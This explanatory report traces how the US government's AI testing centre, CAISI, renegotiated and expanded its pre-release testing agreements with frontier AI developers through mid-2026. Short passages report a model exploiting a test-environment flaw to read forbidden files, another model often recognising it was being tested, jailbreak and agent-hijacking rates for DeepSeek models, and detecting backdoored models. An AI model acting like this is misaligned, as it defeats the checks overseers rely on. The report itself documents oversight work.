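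In June, between the two cards, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, Transformer reports. The timing makes this the likeliest reason for the missing section, although it is not known whether the decision also covered what companies could print about CAISI's tests. Some results may also be classified, since the 2026 agreements allow classified testing and the biology scenarios used for GPT-5.5 sound like work that would need it. But that explains the change less well, because in April OpenAI summarised those tests in a few sentences without giving anything sensitive away.

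The cards for later Claude models do not settle the question. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and did not name the partner in its summary. The partner was probably not UK AISI, since Anthropic reportedly declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. It could have been CAISI, METR (a non-profit that also tests Anthropic's models) or a private firm.

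### More than 40 evaluations

NIST announced on May 5, 2026, that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations". "Such" refers to a sentence about testing models before release, "as well as post-deployment assessment and other research", so the figure may include much more than tests of unreleased models. NIST did not say whether a hacking test and a biology test of the same model count as one evaluation or two, or whether a second round on a newer version counts again. It also did not say whether the total includes the Safety Institute's work before June 2025. If it covers the whole period since August 2024, it comes to about two evaluations a month.

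According to NIST, the 40 include some of the most advanced models that "remain unreleased". Some may have been waiting for launch, but the phrase could also mean that companies let CAISI test models they use internally or have decided not to sell. NIST's 2024 announcement had not mentioned testing such models.

Very little of this work is public. The Sonnet and o1 tests have full reports, a system card describes the GPT-5.5 tests in a few paragraphs, and the companies have posted about the work on ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's classifiers. Other system cards may mention a CAISI test in passing, but the outcome of most of the 40 tests is unknown outside the government and the companies.

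NIST has also published a trial from late 2024 in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The aim was to practise testing together, so they chose three established benchmarks, though they acknowledged that two were probably too easy to reveal much. It is unclear whether NIST includes this trial in its total. Meta had already published the model's weights, so the institutes did not need early access.

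DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test the models without the company's permission. CAISI published the results in detail. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

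The biggest differences were in security. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that in jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One DeepSeek model was also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions designed to take over an agent. These gaps are too large to dismiss as noise. But the US government, which published the comparison, wants American AI to win, and CAISI published no equally detailed report on an American model's weaknesses in the same period.

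In 2026, CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4, on nine benchmarks in five fields. NIST described it as the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated. It came close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97% against 100% on one competition test, but was far behind on a software engineering test that CAISI had built, with 44% against 78%. NIST also reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a set of hacking challenges. OpenAI's system card gives no such figure from CAISI's tests before release, so the public learned more about CAISI's measurements of GPT-5.5 from NIST's report on DeepSeek V4 than from OpenAI.

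## How the agreements passed to CAISI and what the renegotiation changed

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This halted the requirement that leading developers share safety test results with the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). It did not cancel the Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which both companies had signed voluntarily. The institute also remained in place. The Biden administration had set it up separately from the order and on a different legal foundation, according to The Conference Board, a business research organisation. In 2024 NIST had presented the tests as building on the order, so the repeal removed part of their stated purpose.

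It was less clear who would run the tests. The institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the new AI order Trump signed three days after the repeal did not address the institute's future. Elizabeth Kelly, the director who had negotiated the two agreements, left on February 5, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Reports of job cuts at NIST followed two weeks later, and Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for".

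American testers nevertheless seem to have kept working that spring. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and later wrote that the American and British institutes had both tested its jailbreak defences on models like Opus 4 before deployment.

### Lutnick's directives

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the Safety Institute would become CAISI and remain inside NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The statement lists six duties for CAISI:

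- write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
- assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign ones and "the state of international AI competition"
- look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
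- develop and run evaluations with other agencies, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and work for American dominance of international AI standards

Lutnick did not mention OpenAI or Anthropic, but his instruction to make voluntary agreements gave CAISI a clear reason to keep the two it had inherited. He also narrowed CAISI's focus to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not define "demonstrable", but the word probably excludes risks that testers cannot yet measure. The list does not include bias and discrimination, which companies had promised to test for in 2023. It also leaves out nuclear weapons, possibly because so much nuclear information is secret and Lutnick had asked CAISI to lead only unclassified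 work. However, "such as" leaves room for other risks.

CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation is in tension with its testing role, because it was to examine American companies' products while also defending those companies' interests abroad. The Safety Institute's 2024 announcement described no comparable duty to defend companies. There is no evidence that this duty has distorted a test result.

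These directives matter more than a minister's press statement usually would, because the center still had no founding statute in May 2026. That month, Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that some lawmakers had introduced bills to make it more permanent. Until one passes, a commerce secretary can rewrite CAISI's duties and ask companies to renegotiate again.

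### The AI Action Plan

In July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which makes a different case for testing than Kelly had made when NIST announced the 2024 agreements. Kelly had argued that safety was essential to innovation. According to the plan, dangerous abilities will probably appear in American models first because the United States leads in AI. Those models are therefore "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have, and the government can learn what to defend against by testing them.

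The plan recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that have relevant expertise. It restores radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons to the list of risks, alongside chemical and biological weapons and hacking. Under the plan, CAISI would also help build and update national security tests, and several agencies, including CAISI, would recruit leading AI researchers.

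Other tasks have little to do with the two memoranda. They include checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, holding twice-yearly meetings on evaluation methods and helping prepare incident response teams for AI failures. The recommendation on testing with developers sets no deadline and does not mention the existing agreements, so it explains why CAISI might want to revise them but does not show when CAISI made the revisions.

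### Work with both companies in September 2025

That September, both companies described their work with CAISI as a continuation of their work with the Safety Institute. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it had voluntary agreements with both institutes and had worked with CAISI "for more than a year", although CAISI had had that name for only three months. Anthropic referred to its "respective agreements" with the two institutes and wrote that initial consultations had grown into continuous testing.

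NIST also counted the earlier period as CAISI's own, writing that the center had assisted American developers for the last year. But it now traced that work to the AI Action Plan, which was two months old. The UK AI Security Institute was still involved. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it credited its successful work with CAISI and the two companies to the US-UK partnership, and wrote that it wanted to continue.

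None of these statements mentions a new memorandum. The closest is OpenAI's remark that it had "recently expanded" the partnership to cover the security of its products. OpenAI made the remark when introducing CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, so it most likely meant a new kind of test. An amendment to the memorandum is possible, but OpenAI did not mention one.

### When the memoranda changed

The first official mention of a renegotiation came on May 5, 2026, when NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST wrote that these built on earlier partnerships, "which have been renegotiated" to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, but it did not say when the renegotiation took place. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", but did not say when the updated MOUs were signed.

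*U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Werner, 2024) gives an earlier date, in an update that the consultancy BABL AI later added and marked August 2025. The update reports that CAISI had reaffirmed both partnerships "through new Memoranda of Understanding". It cites no source, and the only term it describes is early access for government researchers, which the 2024 memoranda already provided. It may be a muddled account of the 2024 agreements. If CAISI had signed new memoranda in August, the companies would have had an obvious chance to mention them in September, when they were publicising the partnership.

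Secondary accounts that date the renewal to September 2025 have the same problem. Four organisations published statements about the partnerships that month, and none reported a renewal. A reader could easily have mistaken the coordinated publicity for news of a renewal.

If the revised memoranda reflect the AI Action Plan, CAISI cannot have completed them before late July 2025. That leaves a little over nine months in which it could have done so, and the later part is more likely because the revisions were not mentioned in September. NIST also described the agreements with all the developers together and in the same terms, so CAISI may have revised the two older memoranda to match a text it was negotiating with the three new companies. If so, it probably completed them in early 2026. This is only an inference, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have signed months apart.

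A House Science Committee summary (2026), written for a hearing that January, still listed "unclassified evaluations" among CAISI's tasks. This is weak evidence that the classified testing NIST announced in May was not yet in place under the memoranda, because the committee was paraphrasing Lutnick's statement of June 2025.

The companies have not clarified the date. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the company had given the government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*). His post confirms that OpenAI was still taking part, but not on what terms. Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on its revised memorandum.

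Anthropic's position was more surprising because another part of the government was trying to cut ties with it. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools within six months, and two lawsuits were still open in May. Claims Journal warned that the dispute might complicate any testing agreement with the Commerce Department. But testing a model is different from buying it, and the spokesperson's word "ongoing" is the best public evidence that the memorandum survived the dispute.

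Some coverage also misreported which companies had renegotiated. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* described "a renegotiated deal between the three companies" and CAISI, but NIST called those three agreements new and used "renegotiated" for its previously announced partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk and Claims Journal both read the announcement this way, and the spokesperson's comment to Axios supports that reading. CIO Dive made a smaller mistake, reporting that the updated terms included directives "from CAISI" when the directives were Lutnick's orders to CAISI.

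### The two announcements compared

Without the memoranda, the nearest thing to a comparison of their terms is a comparison of NIST's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026.

| Subject | August 2024 | May 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research and testing for AI safety | Measuring frontier abilities and improving AI security | Testing kept, safety no longer mentioned |
| Risks covered | "A range of risk areas" | Risks related to national security | Narrower wording |
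| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Evaluation before release and assessment after it | Kept |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards | Newly stated |
| Who tests | The Safety Institute | CAISI, with evaluators from across government | Other agencies newly stated |
| Where | Not mentioned | Classified settings possible | Newly stated |
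| Foreign partners | UK AISI helps with feedback | Not mentioned | No longer mentioned |
| Use of results | Feedback on safety improvements | Voluntary product improvements, and informing government about AI abilities and international competition | Feedback kept, competition newly stated |
| Policy basis | Biden's order and the companies' voluntary commitments | Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan | Replaced |
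| Adapting to new AI | Not mentioned | Flexible drafting | Newly stated |

The original and renegotiated agreements have the same core. Government staff can test a model before and after its release, they do research with the developer, and the developer decides what to do about their findings. In 2026 NIST dropped the phrase "major new models" and referred more generally to models that are not yet public, which could give CAISI access to more models. But it still did not explain who decides which models CAISI tests.

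In its May 2026 announcement, NIST also said that the agreements with American developers helped the government understand "the state of international AI competition". The same phrase had appeared in Lutnick's statement and the AI Action Plan, but Lutnick listed the subject separately from the voluntary agreements, and the plan included it in a recommendation about adversaries' AI. Under the 2026 description, a test of an unreleased American model could both find its dangers and show how far ahead of Chinese models it is.

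NIST also wrote that the agreements had the "flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". This might let CAISI and a company add a new kind of test without signing another document, which would be useful because the work on ChatGPT Agent was quite different from the earlier model tests. It might also mean that the memoranda leave most terms open, such as how many days testers get. NIST gave no example that would show which interpretation is more accurate.

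The 2026 announcement does not use the word "safety". The word was prominent in 2024, in large part because it was in the institute's name, but NIST also wrote then of safety research, safety risks and safety improvements. The 2026 announcement also drops the 2024 references to the British institute, Biden's order and the voluntary commitments of 2023.

### What the comparison can't show

NIST wrote both texts as publicity, for administrations with different views of AI. Whatever the memoranda contained, a Trump administration press office had little reason to praise "safe and trustworthy" AI or cite an order that Trump had revoked. Also, the main news in May 2026 was the three new agreements. NIST's later references to "the agreements" seem to cover all five, but NIST did not confirm that every company had accepted the same terms.

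Some of the 2026 announcement describes developers' practices rather than the terms of the agreements. NIST wrote that the agreements "support" classified testing, which is a claim about their terms. It also wrote that developers "frequently provide" models with reduced safeguards, which is a practice the agreements might not mention. Developers were already doing this before 2026. OpenAI gave the institutes a version of o1 without all its planned protections in 2024, and Anthropic was supplying completely unprotected models by September 2025. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes too far in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such terms in 2024. Both companies did provide such models, but NIST's announcement that year didn't mention safeguards.

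CAISI and UK AISI had their own memorandum, as FedScoop reported in 2024, and each had separate agreements with the companies. They could therefore keep cooperating even if CAISI's memoranda didn't mention it, so UK AISI's absence doesn't show that CAISI had excluded it. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 only weeks before the announcement, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* cites testing partnerships with both institutes. The US government's request about British testing came later.

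### The TRAINS Taskforce

Testing by several agencies was not new in 2026 either. The Safety Institute had set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024, while Biden was still president, to carry out part of a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired it, and its first members came from:

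- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

The members were to share expertise and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Specialists from several of the member agencies had contributed to the o1 tests before the end of 2024.

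On May 4, 2026, the day before it announced the new agreements, NIST updated its page about the TRAINS taskforce to say that more than ten agencies were taking part. The DeepLearning.AI article nevertheless called TRAINS a "new multi-agency task force" and reported that it would evaluate the models. NIST had said only that evaluators from across government "may participate" in CAISI's tests and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

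### Testing in classified settings

Some test questions about weapons are classified, because asking whether a model could solve a particular problem in nuclear weapon design requires describing the problem. An evaluator cannot send such a question through an ordinary API to a company's servers. The model has to run on computers approved for classified information, and the people who write the questions and read the answers need security clearances. A developer could install a copy of the model on a government system or run it in a commercial data centre approved for classified work. NIST did not say which of these arrangements the agreements allow, or whether any of the developer's staff may see the results.

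Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST's wording is weaker because an agreement can support classified testing without requiring it for every model.

The wording still differs clearly from that of June 2025, when Lutnick told CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations". The center's remit may have grown in the following months, but it is more likely that CAISI arranges access to the models while agencies with their own secret networks and specialists lead the classified work. That would fit both Lutnick's instruction and NIST's mention of outside evaluators. Classified tests may also have started before the announcement. The taskforce's nuclear work would have been hard to do without secret information, and in the spring of 2026 CAISI worked with other parts of the government on the biology tests of GPT-5.5.

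### A change of substance or of wording

The first argument that something important changed concerns the center's purpose. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece excerpted by Harvard's Kennedy School, argued that the new name marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Carvao wrote about the renaming ten months before NIST disclosed the renegotiation, but the argument also applies to the memoranda, because an office with a few dozen staff cannot test everything and its stated purpose affects which tests it runs. A center responsible for national security and competition with China has less reason to spend a week testing whether a model discriminates against job applicants.

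The Safety Institute's record weakens this argument. Its published tests, and the early priorities that Christina Knight later described, were already mostly about national security, although the phrase "a range of risk areas" sounded broader.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the June 2025 reorganisation as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Tom's Hardware similarly wrote in May 2026 that the center's core function had "remained largely the same" despite the change in rhetoric. Axios reported early in Trump's term that the institute was expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but noted in 2026 that it had continued testing models. OpenAI has described CAISI as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump",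 but it had a reason to stress continuity because it was arguing at the time for a single national system to replace differing state rules.

The evidence up to May 2026 suggests that the testing itself continued much as before. The companies kept submitting models, the taskforce grew, and most of what NIST newly described was already happening. The purpose of the testing did change, and some consequences were visible by then, such as CAISI measuring DeepSeek V4 against GPT-5.5.

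If the renegotiation changed the terms substantively, the change most likely concerned classified testing, because a company would probably want written rules before letting its unreleased model onto a secret network. When test questions are secret, even a tester who wants to publish can release little more than a general conclusion. The institutes could publish their o1 results task by task, with scores and methods, because they had used public challenges and unclassified questions.

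## What changed when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined

On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, raising the number of known signatories from two to five. CAISI could now expect to see Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's own models before the public did, as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Events that spring had shown why agreements with only two companies were not enough. Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). If a second company can develop the same dangerous ability that quickly, a third probably will too, and testers with access to only the first two companies' models may not see it in the third's until after release.

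### Who is covered and who is not

The five companies that signed make ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Meta, another major American developer of frontier models, had not signed as of June 24, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan said the company was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon" (Quartz, 2026). The Commerce Department called such talks standard practice for CAISI, according to Herald Business, a Korean newspaper.

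Meta's absence matters more than it would have two years earlier. The company used to publish the weights of its Llama models, so three governments' institutes could test Llama 3.1 in 2024 without early access. Quartz contrasts the open Llama models with Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026. If Meta doesn't publish a model's weights, CAISI needs the company's help to test anything that ordinary users can't access.

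Meta did bring in a private tester, Apollo Research. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Apollo found that the model had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed, meaning that Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested. Meta also found that Muse Spark complied with fewer requests for help with hacking than competing models did. Apollo's finding makes this result less reassuring, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use.

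There is no public sign that Meta has signed with CAISI since June. In August the White House invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to review a draft of a separate voluntary testing framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Later that month, the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) did not say which companies were taking part in the new programme, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

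On September 30, Meta signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, with no announced means of enforcement. The commitment is not an agreement with CAISI. Meta may have signed one of those without an announcement, since the Commerce Department had by then taken down even its announcement from May.

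Amazon and Nvidia also build AI models, and NIST named neither in May. The groups of companies behind the main voluntary promises overlap only partly:

| Company | Announced agreement with CAISI or its predecessor | White House promises, July 2023 | White House commitment, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
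| Google | May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Yes | Not listed |
| xAI | May 2026 | No | Yes |
| Meta | None | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | None | Yes | Not listed |
| Nvidia | None | No | Yes |

Whether the five companies are "every major developer" depends partly on who counts as major. Amazon and Nvidia are debatable, since they are better known for cloud computing and chips than for their models. Meta is harder to leave out, because the administration was trying to reach an agreement with it.

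### What each company brought

Microsoft published the most informative statement of the three, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The company announced separate agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, and said the work would include testing its frontier models, assessing safeguards and reducing risks to national security and public safety.

The American part is mostly about testing methods. Microsoft and NIST plan to improve "adversarial assessments", which look for unexpected behaviour, possible misuse and ways a system can fail. Microsoft compares them to stress tests of a car's airbags and brakes. The two will develop shared datasets, frameworks and workflows so that other testers can repeat an evaluation and get comparable results. This would address a weakness in the published tests of 2024, in which one model's scores differed between reports.

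The British part is closer to the tests that UK AISI already ran on other companies' models. It covers methods for evaluating high-risk abilities and the safeguards against them. Unlike the American part, it also includes research on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive contexts. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists the same subjects and refers readers to Microsoft for the rest.

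Microsoft's post mentions testing "Microsoft's frontier models" but does not say that it would hand them over before release. The promise of early access comes from NIST's announcement, which refers to CAISI's agreements with developers in general. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only Microsoft's post might think the company had agreed mainly to a research project.

Microsoft also runs other developers' models, including OpenAI's, for its cloud customers. Its agreement probably doesn't give CAISI early access to those models, because Microsoft mentioned only its own and probably couldn't hand over another company's unreleased model without permission. CAISI can already access OpenAI's models under OpenAI's own memorandum.

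Microsoft's experience as a host could still be useful. The company wrote that the joint work builds on its red team's research and tools "to detect compromised models at scale". A compromised model is one that someone has tampered with, for instance by training it to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. A company that hosts models from many sources needs a quick way to find such tampering. CAISI needs one too, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick told it to look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems. Hosting also affects safeguards, because different companies can apply different filters to the same model. CAISI could compare those filters after release, although Microsoft did not mention any such plan.

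Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have published comparable statements, so NIST's few sentences are the main evidence of what the two companies agreed to.

Google DeepMind had already let UK AISI test its models by June 2024. In November 2025 Google said it had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, and a month later Google DeepMind signed a new memorandum with the institute on safety research.

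UK AISI shared results on an Anthropic model with its American counterpart in 2024. If it did the same with Gemini, American officials already knew something about Google's unreleased models before Google signed, and CAISI may have gained less from the agreement than it seems. Direct access still lets CAISI choose the tests and makes classified testing possible.

The agreement was probably a bigger step for xAI than for Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which have longer public records of government testing. xAI was not among the seven companies that made promises at the White House in July 2023, the month Elon Musk announced its founding. It won a Pentagon contract in July 2025 alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but a company can sell the military a finished model without letting testers examine its next one.

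### Whether the five agreements match

NIST described CAISI's agreements with developers as a group and noted no exceptions, which suggests that they all include testing before release, assessment after it and joint research. A shared template would also be the easiest way for a small office to manage five partners.

Microsoft's post is the best evidence that the agreements differ beyond that core. It describes shared datasets and tools for finding compromised models, which look designed around Microsoft's strengths and which NIST did not mention in its general description. The research parts therefore probably vary by company. The access terms may vary too, since NIST wrote that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced safeguards, which leaves open whether all five do. A Commerce Department spokesperson called the OpenAI and Anthropic documents MOUs, while NIST used only the word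 "agreements" for the three new ones. Without the texts, there is no way to tell whether the legal form differs or only the wording.

### Why the announcement came in May 2026

NIST linked the agreements to Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Those explain why CAISI wanted more partners, but not why it signed the agreements when it did, since both were already at least nine months old.

Anthropic's Mythos model is a better explanation. Anthropic said it was more effective than humans at identifying software vulnerabilities. Officials feared that even inexperienced hackers could use it against the power grid, banks and government agencies, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post story. The NSA was already testing Mythos, several people told Defense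 One (2026). NIST did not mention the model, but CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the new agreements came "at a critical moment".

On May 4, the day before the announcement, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on testing AI models before release. An official source confirmed this to Nextgov/FCW the next day. The proposed order and the agreements probably grew out of the same alarm about Mythos. The news report did not cause the agreements, since CAISI could hardly have negotiated three of them overnight.

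The prospect of mandatory review may also have encouraged the companies to finish their talks. That week Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested testing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration tests new drugs, and releasing them only once they were "proven safe". The idea alarmed the industry. Within hours, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". Officials were still arguing over whether testing should be mandatory, as some in the intelligence agencies wanted, according to MEXC's summary.

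A voluntary agreement with a measurement agency was more attractive to developers than a drug-style approval system. OpenAI had faced a similar choice in 2024, when it signed with the Safety Institute while California was considering a stricter law. But no company has said it signed to avoid stricter rules, and Google and Microsoft had supported voluntary testing in principle since 2023.

Industry groups welcomed the agreements, Nextgov/FCW reported. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, called CAISI "the right institutional home within government" for evaluation and for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". Cooper also argued that frontier models should be tested at the federal level, and that a strong CAISI could help the United States work with other countries.

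These preferences are unsurprising for software companies, which would rather deal with one cooperative federal office than with many state regulators. Cooper's remark about the right home became more significant soon afterward, when a fight over that question became public.

### The missing web page

According to MEXC's summary, CAISI took the announcement down on Friday, May 8, three days after publishing it. On May 11, Rozen reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the link to the announcement led to an error message, "Sorry, we cannot find that page". It later redirected to CAISI's own site. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

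The missing page was a press release. The terms of the agreements do not appear to have ever been public, though headlines such as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* could give the impression that the government had withdrawn them. NIST had also emailed the press release to subscribers, so the text survived, and Microsoft had announced its agreement on its own website.

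The page does not seem to have returned. In July, Transformer wrote that the department had removed it without explanation. On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the "specific justifications" for the removal and for other decisions about CAISI. Khanna wanted an answer by September 1, but none appears to be public.

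The best available explanation comes from the Washington Post article *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, which describes an administration sharply split over who should evaluate AI models. ONCD, the White House's cyber office, had proposed a large evaluation center within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials objected, and some argued that CAISI had already built a robust testing system and hired specialists with advanced degrees. According to MEXC's summary, the Post reported that the page came down because of sentiments within the White House.

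The summary doesn't name the office whose feelings were a concern, but ONCD is the obvious candidate. NIST's announcement had called CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI. ONCD was promoting a rival center at the time, and its staff could easily have read that sentence as a public attempt to settle which center would have that role.

This account is uncertain because the Post's sources were anonymous, and any on the Commerce side of what one called a "knife fight" had an interest in blaming the White House. It is also unclear how many of them knew specifically about the web page. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a third group in the dispute, officials who favoured the AI industry. They might have disliked the page for a different reason, because it made the administration look as if it was starting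 to regulate AI in the same week as Hassett's remark.

An ordinary technical fault seems less likely than either. The department could easily have said so, and the later redirect suggests that someone changed the link deliberately. The Post's explanation is plausible and fits the timing, but the evidence that the White House was displeased is stronger than the evidence that ONCD played a part.

The agreements seem to have stayed in force. On June 24, more than six weeks after the page disappeared, The Next Web still listed all five companies as working with the government on early testing. The Commerce Department was then negotiating with Meta, which it would have had little reason to do if it had abandoned the other agreements. In July, two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that its testing of frontier models was continuing.

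### More companies, but not necessarily deeper tests

Signing an agreement shows that a company is willing to cooperate, but not how long CAISI gets with each model, what it tests or whether the company changes anything as a result. Published reports and the companies' own accounts provide some of this information for OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is very little comparable evidence for Google, Microsoft and xAI.

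NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations dates from the day the new agreements were announced, so it must largely reflect earlier work. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, so CAISI had at most eight weeks after the announcement to publish anything about the new partners' models.

After that, in July, CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to Khanna's letter, they found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that use security flaws) or carry out hacking operations. So the restriction either had exceptions or did not apply to joint work on Chinese models. CAISI does not appear to have published a similar assessment of a Gemini, Grok or Microsoft model.

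The remaining place to look for published findings from the three new agreements is the companies' own system cards. Transformer reported in July that recent cards did not mention CAISI, but this covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if a Gemini or Grok card mentioned CAISI, it might reveal as little about the results as OpenAI's card for o1 did. Microsoft has promised to "share what we learn" as its partnerships progress, but it set no date and did not say whether this would include flaws in its own models.

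CAISI's budget is another reason to doubt that testing became deeper. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The Safety Institute had $10 million in 2024, when it signed its first two agreements. Divided evenly among the companies with agreements, funding fell from $5 million each to $3 million each. The amount available for testing each company's models is smaller, because CAISI also tests Chinese models and writes guidelines.

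Specialists from other agencies and better tools can make up some of the difference. If CAISI can reuse the same tests on every company's models, a sixth or seventh model takes much less work to test than the first. Officials could also compare results more easily and tell whether a new hacking ability was limited to one model or common across the industry. Microsoft's project with NIST could help, since such testing needs shared datasets and repeatable workflows. But Microsoft would then have helped write tests that CAISI might later use on Microsoft's own models and those of its competitors.

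## Who controls the tests and their results since June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, four weeks after NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The order put other agencies in charge of the government's most sensitive test of new models, and it gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the final decision on which models are unusually good at hacking. CAISI kept its agreements with the five companies, but about a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

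### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers the testing of only one kind of ability, hacking. Its third section describes the following process:

1. The Treasury, defense and homeland security secretaries build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of how well AI models can hack. The defense secretary works through the NSA, and the homeland security secretary through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
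2. They consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, who works through the director of NIST.
3. A threshold on the benchmark defines a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, defense officials.
4. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
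5. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
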